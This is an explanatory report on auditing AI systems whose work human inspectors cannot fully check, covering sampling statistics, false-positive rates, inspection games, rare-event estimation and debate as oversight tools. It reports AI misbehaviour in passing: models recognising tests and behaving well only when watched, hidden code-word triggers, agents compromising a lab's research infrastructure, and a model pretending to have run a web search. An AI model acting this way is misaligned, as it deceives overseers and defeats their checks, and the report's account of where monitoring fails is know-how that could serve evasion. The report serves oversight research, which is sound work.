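# Auditing and inspecting AI systems whose outputs human inspectors cannot verify

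## What an inspector checks, and when checking stops working

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a claim or standard that ends in a stated conclusion. Accountants audit company books, and aviation authorities audit aircraft factories. Researchers, companies and governments now also audit artificial intelligence, including general systems that write software and carry out research. An inspector examines such a system for a regulator or another outside party. Inspection involves opening the files, running the system and questioning the staff. The auditee is the organisation being audited, which for AI is usually the developer.

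Evaluation is narrower than auditing. An evaluator measures how well a system does on a set of tasks, and the score becomes an audit conclusion only once someone has said what score is good enough. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that developers mostly evaluate before release, on fixed test sets, whereas an audit can continue while the system is in use and its users and data keep changing. The paper also shows that people can draw different conclusions from the same data if they apply different standards. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the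 same rate of reoffending in each group.

Suppose an inspector is responsible for a laboratory whose AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, complete 10,000 pieces of research a quarter, each consisting of some code, one or more experiments and a written conclusion. The inspector can examine that output directly, or examine the process behind it: which data the agents used, how many experiments they ran before they reported one, and whether anybody reviewed the result. The inspector can also examine the organisation, including its rules for halting a project, its staffing and its incentives. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate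 Risks from Automated AI Research* that an audit under that standard checks whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand what they are building.

An inspector's access limits what they can check. Vadlamani and colleagues describe external researchers as typically having "black-box" access, meaning they can send a system inputs and read its outputs. Regulators may also see documents and logs, and only internal teams routinely see everything. Much outside scrutiny therefore relies on outputs. It works as long as the inspector can read enough of them, tell sound work from faulty work, and assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody is examining it.

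### Too much to read

Volume is already a problem inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is probably an undercount, since Anthropic cannot trace every line and other automatic tools wrote some of the remainder. Bodkin and colleagues collect similar statements from Google, which says AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it, and from OpenAI, which gives a figure of 80%. The companies may count differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

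Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But the quantity determines how much an inspector has to read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the growth in hours of work. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than humans did, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

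Some of the people who oversee AI-written code say they have largely stopped reading it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon described asking a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first had produced, and added that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the team responsible says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

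Broader data give a less stark picture than a handful of statements, which cannot settle how common this is. Bodkin and colleagues compared code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with review between late 2025 and mid-2026. In both periods, another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools, the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, with the rate dropping to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Comments are only a proxy for attention, and a long, repetitive change may need few of them, but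 the pattern fits reviewers who still approve changes but look less closely at each one.

In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leads by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 82% said staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, according to Inc. Russia. Yet 58% said they grasp only the general intent of such code. Elsewhere, reviewers have kept up their effort but the queue has grown. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found developers producing 30% more code with AI, with no statistically significant increase in finished software, while the average review lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) accordingly revises his earlier advice that programmers review every generated line. He argues that every change still needs some review and a person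 who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is no longer the only way to provide that review.

The laboratory with 10,000 pieces a quarter cannot have them all read in full. Bodkin and colleagues budget about 1,000 auditor-hours, or some 45 hours per audit, for a pilot of 22 audits in which researchers would have to explain their own work. At that rate, auditing the whole quarter's output would take about 455,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 900 auditors. Even skimming each piece for an hour would occupy 20 people. If volume were the only difficulty, though, the inspector could still judge any single piece correctly, and the remedy would be to choose well what to read or to find a cheaper reader.

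### Work too hard to judge, and systems that notice the test

More time does not help an inspector who cannot tell whether a piece of work is right. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, contrast open-ended analysis with the output of older, single-purpose AI. The builders of an image classifier define correct answers in advance, so anyone can count its errors. An open-ended analysis has no such definition. Its facts may all be true while its reasoning is faulty, or it may omit the one piece of evidence that mattered. Automatic tests solve only part of this problem. Relins and Birks cite Rein, who found in 2025 that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

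Their argument concerns policing, and it does not hold equally for all research. Formal mathematics is the clearest exception. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm a result regardless of who or what produced it. This suggests that where inspectors lack expertise, the remedy is to give them help or to require the system to attach a certificate, which is evidence that lets a weaker checker confirm the answer. Such methods are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. That may be true of the researchers who build the systems, but a regulator's inspectors start with less knowledge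 of the field and will probably encounter work they cannot understand sooner.

A system may also behave well only because someone is examining it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test ran. Vadlamani and colleagues cite that scandal as an example of a manipulated benchmark, along with a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on CaffeineMark, a test of software speed. In both cases, any deception would have been the manufacturer's. An AI system may itself distinguish a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour without any instruction from the developer. Even an expert inspector who read every test result would then see only the good behaviour, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The inspector needs evidence from ordinary use, tests that the system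 cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or some view of the system's internal computation.

### Four responses

Regulators and developers have four broad responses, which they can combine. One is instrumentation, which means recording what a system does or computes so that inspectors can check the records as well as the outputs. In the laboratory, inspectors could use a complete log of experiments to see whether a reported success was the agents' only run or the best of fifty. OpenAI, for example, expanded its monitoring after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Ding and colleagues examined 24 published research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds (starting values for chance elements) or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

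In sampling, the inspector closely studies 200 of the 10,000 pieces, chosen at random, and infers the condition of the rest. In delegated testing, the laboratory or a firm it hires reruns the important experiments, and the inspector checks the testers' work instead of repeating it. In automated auditing, AI systems do part or all of the audit. For example, one model might read all 10,000 pieces and pass the suspicious ones to the inspector. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code before they are merged.

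None of these methods resolves all three difficulties. A random sample saves reading time, but it is useless to an inspector who cannot judge the items in it. Delegated testing adds expertise but gives up some independence, since the testers may work for the auditee. Logs of ordinary operation show how the system behaves outside a staged test, provided that it cannot alter them, but they add to the material to be inspected. Automated auditing attracts much interest because it could relieve the shortages of both time and expertise, but inspectors must then decide whether to trust the auditing model. In the LeadDev survey that Inc. Russia reports, 47% of respondents said their companies let AI agents check code that the same systems had written. An agent that misunderstood a task while writing the code may misunderstand it again while checking. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in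 which one weakness defeats several checks at once.

### How accurate is a check?

Suppose that 100 of the laboratory's 10,000 pieces are faulty, meaning that their conclusions do not follow from their experiments. The base rate, the share of all items that are faulty, is 1%. An automated auditor reads everything and flags 80 of the 100 faulty pieces, so its sensitivity, the share of faulty items it flags, is 80%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound pieces, so its false-positive rate, the share of sound items it flags, is 5%.

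The inspector receives 575 flagged pieces, and only 80 of them, about 14%, are faulty. The auditor has not performed badly. Sound pieces outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The same auditor, with unchanged sensitivity and false-positive rate, would give very different results at other base rates:

| Faulty pieces in 10,000 | Faulty pieces flagged | Faulty pieces missed | Sound pieces flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
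|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 500 | under 2% |

For rare faults, a low false-positive rate matters a great deal. Cutting it from 5% to 1% in the middle row would leave 99 false alarms, and 45% of the flags would be correct. Sensitivity means little when quoted alone, because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug but save nobody any reading. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That sensitivity is useful to know, since those bugs had got past skilled engineers, but Anthropic gave no false-positive rate with it.

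Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user sets the threshold at which an item is flagged. Researchers often summarise such a check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one. Suppose two faulty items score 9 and 4, and three sound items score 6, 3 and 1. The faulty item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the threshold, so it is useful for comparing checks but a poor guide to workload. With a threshold of 4, this check catches both faulty items and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 7, it raises no false alarms but misses one faulty item.

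### What each kind of evidence can show

All of these measures require someone to know which pieces are faulty, and in the laboratory nobody does. Theorists make assumptions, for instance that the inspector draws the sample at random, and derive results that are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experimenters can plant the faults themselves, as in an auditing game, where one team hides a flaw in a model and another team, or an AI, tries to find it. They can then count the misses exactly, though a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises on its own.

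Field studies of working inspectors capture deadlines, fatigue and familiarity with the auditee, which experiments tend to leave out. But faults that nobody found do not appear in the data, so sensitivity is hard to estimate. Case histories can trace how an inspection regime broke down, but people usually write them because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often regimes fail. Records of real AI audits come closest to the laboratory in the example. They can show what access the auditors had, what they tried and what they found. Finding nothing could mean that the system was sound or that the check was weak.

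## The mathematics of sampling: what a partial inspection can establish

An inspector who checks 200 of the laboratory's 10,000 pieces and finds nothing wrong has learned something about the other 9,800. The inspector can calculate how much using elementary probability, but only under assumptions about how they chose the pieces and whether they would have recognised a fault. Some of these assumptions are harmless in practice, but if others are false, the result is meaningless.

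### Finding at least one fault

Let p be the share of pieces that are faulty. Assume for now that the inspector picks pieces at random and recognises every fault. One random piece is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n pieces in a sample are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An inspector who wants a detection chance of P sets this expression equal to P, takes logarithms and solves for the sample size:

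n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 5% and P = 90%, this gives 2.303/0.0513 = 44.9, so the inspector needs 45 checks. Bodkin and colleagues publish a table of these sample sizes for their proposed comprehension audits, where a failure means the responsible researchers cannot explain their own work. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last applies the same formula to p = 1%.

| Failure rate | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
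|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The total number of pieces does not appear in the formula. Forty-five checks give the same assurance whether the laboratory produces 10,000 pieces a quarter or ten million, which makes sampling attractive when output is growing quickly. The required sample grows as the fault rate falls, roughly doubling each time the rate halves.

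At low failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to follow risk cues, such as signs that nobody reviewed a change. Auditors should find more faults per audit this way, but the share of faults among suspicious pieces is a poor guide to the share among all pieces. So they also want auditors to choose some audits at random, so that the results can show a trend.

Finding a fault is also much easier than measuring how common faults are. Suppose the inspector finds two faulty pieces in a sample of 200. The best estimate of the fault rate is 1%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or from a dozen to more than 350 faulty pieces in the quarter. Finding two faults may justify a closer look, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the laboratory had improved since last quarter.

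Bodkin and colleagues assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful where teams share data and code. Suppose the laboratory has 100 teams of equal size, and five of them used a corrupted dataset that ruined all their work, so the fault rate is 5%. An inspector who saves time by checking 15 pieces from each of three teams makes 45 checks but has only three chances of picking a bad team. The chance of detecting a fault falls from 90% to about 14%. Drawing the 45 pieces at random from the whole laboratory would bring it back to about 90%.

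### What a clean sample rules out

If n checks turn up no faults, the true fault rate p may still be above zero. The probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all but very small samples, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 200 clean checks the bound is 1.5%, so a quarter's output of 10,000 pieces could still contain 150 faulty ones. If all 22 audits in the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose came back clean, the failure rate could still be about 13%.

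The 95% attached to this bound means that a laboratory with a rate above 1.5% would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1.5%. An inspector who had good reason to expect faults beforehand should stay more worried than the bound alone suggests.

These formulas treat the supply of items as endless. Nuclear inspectors, who verify stores with a known number of items, use a version for finite populations:

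n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

Here N is the number of items in the store, n is the number to check, d is the number of faulty items the inspector wants to be able to detect, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. A random sample of n items misses any particular faulty item with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

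If a thief has emptied four of the 200 sealed containers in a store and β is 5%, then n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.473), or 106 containers, where 0.473 is the fourth root of 0.05. The earlier formula, with a fault rate of 2%, gives 149. Its answer is larger because it doesn't account for the way each sound container the inspector opens leaves fewer places for the empty ones to be.

The choice of d matters more than this correction, because sampling saves much less work when one fault is enough to cause harm than when harm requires many. If a single empty container would be a disaster, then d = 1, the formula simplifies to n = N(1 − β), and inspectors have to open 190 of the 200 containers. Likewise, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding one sabotaged experiment among 10,000 has to examine 9,500 of them.

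### When the inspector can miss a fault

The calculation so far assumes that the inspector recognises every fault on sight. Now let s be the inspector's sensitivity, the probability of noticing a fault when checking a faulty piece. A random check finds a fault only if the piece is faulty and the inspector notices, which has probability s × p. The chance of finding at least one fault in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

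Suppose s is 17%, a figure from an experiment on human reviewers. At a 5% fault rate, each check has a 0.85% chance of finding a fault. The chance that 45 audits find at least one fault falls from 90% to 32%, and getting back to 90% takes about 270 audits. At roughly 45 hours an audit, that is about 12,000 hours of work instead of 2,000. The upper bound on the fault rate after a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), so 200 clean checks would be compatible with a fault rate of nearly 9%. In the store of containers, an inspector with this sensitivity who opened all 200 would still have a 47% chance of missing all four empty ones.

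The figure of 270 also depends on misses being independent, so that every faulty piece has the same 17% chance of discovery regardless of whether the others were found. But reviewers might always notice one kind of fault, which makes up 17% of the total, and never notice the rest. A sample of 270 would still probably include a fault of the visible kind. For the other kinds, s is zero, so the detection formula gives 1 − 1^n = 0 for any sample size. An inspector who thinks there is an even chance that all of the laboratory's faults are of an invisible kind can therefore be at most 50% confident of detecting one, even by reading everything.

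Auditors can tell these cases apart by planting known faults and giving each piece to several reviewers. If misses are independent, ten reviewers with 17% sensitivity will together catch about 84% of the planted faults. If all ten miss the same faults, they will together catch only 17%, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of check.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) treats sample size and the audit's sensitivity as separate questions about coverage. The OpenAI researchers examined about 700,000 items of real ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of any new type. The researchers claimed only that no new type occurred at a rate above 0.00286%, at which a type would appear 20 times on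 average in a sample of that size. Their bound is higher because they did not count on finding a type that appeared fewer than ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten undiscovered types at once.

Even this more cautious bound assumes perfect recall, meaning that the automated audit, followed by a review of its findings, would recognise any new type that appeared ten times. Williams and colleagues looked back at an earlier model and found that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

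Low sensitivity can also hide a decline. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. If a laboratory's inspectors read all 10,000 pieces, of which 500 are faulty, and catch 34% of the faults, they find 170 errors and miss 330. If output then doubles at the same fault rate, and the same inspectors read faster and catch only 17%, they still find 170 errors, so their records look unchanged, but they now miss 830. Naito's model of reviewers' capacity is an uncalibrated hypothesis, but this arithmetic does not depend on it.

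### When sound work raises alarms

Missed faults are only half of the problem. If a is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + a(1 − p)).

Suppose the inspector with 17% sensitivity has a false-positive rate of 5%, and 1% of the 10,000 pieces are faulty. The inspector flags 17 of the 100 faulty pieces and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about 3% of the flags are correct. A pass is also almost no evidence that a piece is sound, because it lowers the chance of a fault only from 1% to 0.87% (83 of the 9,488 pieces that pass).

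Better sensitivity helps with single pieces, but in a sample, false alarms can still hide the real detections. With 80% sensitivity and the same 5% false-positive rate, a random sample of 200 produces 11.5 flags on average if 1% of the work is faulty, and 10 if none of it is. Chance moves the count by about three in either direction, so the inspector cannot tell the two laboratories apart. Telling them apart with reasonable reliability would take around 5,500 checks, over half the quarter's output. The inspector would also need to know the false-positive rate precisely, because an error of one percentage point would outweigh the difference between the laboratories' flag rates.

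The usual remedy is to examine the flagged pieces again. If an automated auditor with those accuracies reads all 10,000 pieces, and a second, equally accurate check covers only what it flags, both checks will flag 64 faulty pieces and about 25 sound ones. About 72% of the remaining flags are correct, compared with 14% after one pass, but total sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. These figures again assume that the two checks err independently, and a second copy of the same model probably would not err independently of the first.

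### An auditee who expects the inspector

The formulas above treat faults as if they fell at random. A developer that deliberately cuts corners will take the inspector's plans into account. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, and researchers have applied them to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion, among other things. The simplest version, as *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes, fits into a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose a developer gains g by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and instead pays a fine f if the inspector catches it. Its payoffs are:

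| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| Developer violates | −f if caught, g if missed | g |

If the inspector checks with probability q and has sensitivity s, a violator is caught with probability qs. On average, violating is worth (1 − qs)g − qsf. The developer has no reason to violate once this is zero or less, which happens when

qs ≥ g / (g + f).

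With a gain of $10 million and a fine of $40 million, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A perfect inspector deters the developer by checking one case in five. An inspector with 80% sensitivity has to check one in four, and one with 20% sensitivity has to check every case. At 17% sensitivity, the inspector would have to check 118% of cases, which is impossible, so deterrence requires a better check or a bigger fine. If sensitivity stays at 17%, the fine would have to be at least 4.9 times the gain with every case inspected, and about 293 times the gain with only 2% inspected, as with 200 pieces in 10,000.

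False alarms make this worse, because a developer that may be fined anyway has less to gain from complying. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) argues for including both kinds of error in these games, since inspectors have limited staff and equipment. If the inspector in the example wrongly fines 5% of the compliant cases they check, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 25% to 26% at 80% sensitivity. At 20% sensitivity, it rises from 100% to 125%, which is impossible.

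The developer can also exploit the timing of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game due to Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can count the visits already made. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two quarters, and the developer scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for being caught and 0 for complying. If the inspector picks the quarter by tossing a coin, the developer can wait and violate in the second quarter only if the visit has already been used, which gives it an average score of 1/2. The inspector does better to visit in the first quarter with probability 1/3. The developer's average score is then 1/3 whether it violates at once or waits.

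In Dresher's game the inspector loses whatever the violator gains. Maschler dropped that condition, which suits a regulator who would rather prevent a violation than catch one. He also introduced inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces an inspection plan and commits to it. An inspector without such a commitment has a reason to slacken. Suppose each check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit, catching a violation raises it by 20, and a check detects a violation 80% of the time. Once fewer than one case in 16 is a violation, the average check lowers the inspector's payoff overall. The inspector cuts back, the developer notices, and violations rise again towards that level. An inspector who publicly commits to an inspection rate just above the deterrence threshold can avoid this, because the developer's best response is then to comply every time. *Recursive Inspection Games*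 refers readers to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir for a survey of the wider theory.

When a regulator applies these results to AI, the developer pays the fine. The fine may persuade the developer to run a test it would have skipped, or to retrain a model it knows is faulty. But the model neither receives the gain nor pays the fine, so g/(g + f) does not predict whether the model itself will misbehave. A developer that does not know about a fault is not choosing to violate either. In that case, the fine works only by giving the developer a reason to look for faults, and it might discourage the developer from looking if it expects to be punished for whatever it finds.

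### Rare and catastrophic behaviour

A random sample reveals little about very rare behaviour, even when the inspector would recognise it at once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a sample of 200 would miss it 99.98% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about three million checks, all clean, to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. If the behaviour is catastrophic, even one occurrence may be too many, and the inspector then faces the d = 1 case from the store of containers on a far larger scale.

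A count of zero also does not show how rare the behaviour is. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. They add that rare inputs can quickly become common, for instance when someone discovers a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. An average that is accurate for today's users may therefore become inaccurate.

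Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often a model produces outputs that are too rare to measure easily by direct sampling. In importance sampling, they draw outputs from a distorted version of the model that misbehaves more often, and correct for the distortion. Suppose the distorted version gives a certain harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original. If that answer appears 100 times in 500 samples, each appearance counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate for the original model is (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000. With direct sampling, researchers would need tens of thousands of outputs to see the answer even a few times.

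Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built such distorted models by adding a vector associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activations. On five small open models, their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that asking a question only once is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was randomly sampled 10,000 times.

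Another of their results shows that an estimate for one prompt, however precise, is a poor guide to the next. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they put the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at under one in a million. Rewording the request raised it to 19%. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and relies on an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful. The estimate therefore depends on the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

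Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event without building a distorted model. They start many answers to the same prompt, pause them at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the event. They then copy the promising ones and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they sort the answers, though sorting them badly makes it less precise. They still need a scoring rule that defines the event in advance.

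*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights or activations. The method breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. The researchers send a batch of prompts, keep those that produced the most severe behaviour, generate variations on them and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the next batch cross the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or three in 10,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. But the behaviours were excessively long answers and, on the open models, repetition, both of which a computer can measure without judgement. The prompts came from random numbers converted into text, and the researchers say the probabilities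 are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a sample of prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to draw out an unwanted behaviour. They estimate this probability for each sampled prompt, including prompts that never drew out the behaviour in an ordinary test. They take the ten highest values, convert them to a logarithmic scale on which extreme values tend to fall along a straight line, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for that task the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous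 error.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help inspectors decide where to look harder, but that margin is wide for approving a release. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a day's traffic of billions means extrapolating by a factor of at least a million. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

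Williams and colleagues address that assumption by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply. This makes the sample more representative but no larger. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A realistic sample can still give a wrong estimate. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2, an error they attribute mostly to differences between the simulation and the live system.

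A model that misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger, such as a code word, is harder still. Importance sampling needs to find examples of the behaviour, so if nobody can find the trigger, the estimate will probably be zero. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need an example. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two components, and recombined components from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the rare output. The method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling. They tested it only on single-token outputs from models with up to four layers.

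## The theory of weaker checkers: proofs, debate and chains of AI auditors

Sampling is little help to an inspector who cannot recognise a fault. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so inspectors may be able to verify work they could never have produced. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, yet anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. For a suitably chosen 600-digit number, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors, but a laptop can still multiply them instantly, so the factors serve as a certificate for the answer.

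### What has a certificate and what does not

The most developed kind of certificate is a machine-checkable proof. The author states a theorem in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. AI systems now write such proofs too, and an inspector can accept one without following its argument.

The inspector does need to read the theorem. Suppose an agent proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this theorem too, so the agent should also have to prove that the output contains the same items as the input. Most of what an inspector wants to know about an AI system has no short, complete specification like the one for sorting.

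No known certificate proves that a general-purpose model is honest, will never help a user build a weapon, has no hidden trigger, or behaves the same way outside a test. Nobody has a formal definition of honesty that a program could check. Even an exactly defined claim, such as that a model never outputs a particular password, covers far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Auditors can often prove that a fault exists, since a single transcript can show it, but they can rarely prove that a model has no faults.

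Attestation uses secure hardware to sign a record of which code and settings ran. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to use it because it makes logs hard to fabricate, but they stress that it doesn't show that the code behaved correctly. In the laboratory with 10,000 pieces of research, auditors could use attestation to confirm that an experiment ran with the code the agents submitted, but not that the agents' conclusion follows from the result.

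### Questioning a stronger system

A checker who can ask questions can confirm more than one who only reads a certificate. In an interactive proof, a weak checker asks a powerful but untrusted prover randomly chosen questions. For example, a colour-blind inspector has two balls that look identical to them, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but otherwise it can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

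The inspector becomes confident of something they cannot see, but only because they know a question that a bluffing prover cannot answer. Theorists have found such questions for many formal problems, but not for whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know what to ask, because a second AI system looks for the weak points.

### Debate before a limited judge

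*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before a human judge picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

In one example from "AI safety via debate", two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would branch into a huge number of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows a single branch, and the judge has to settle only its last point. If both debaters argue as well as possible,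 that branch gives the same result as the full comparison.

Irving and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this claim. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, it can answer only the questions in the class P. If someone supplies certificates, it can also confirm the "yes" answers to questions in the class NP. By judging debates between perfect players, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

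Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can achieve this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She also has to say how many are below 50. If she correctly says 15, she is claiming 11 in the upper half, where there are only 10, so Bob challenges that half. Alice has to divide it again, and after about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to add a few numbers and test one. A range of 2^100 numbers, too many for any computer to go through, would take about 100 rounds.

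They also tried debate in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In a debate, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. Without that commitment, the honest player won on 74.4%.

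*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for code review. One AI system writes a large change, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, until the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the live system uses. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

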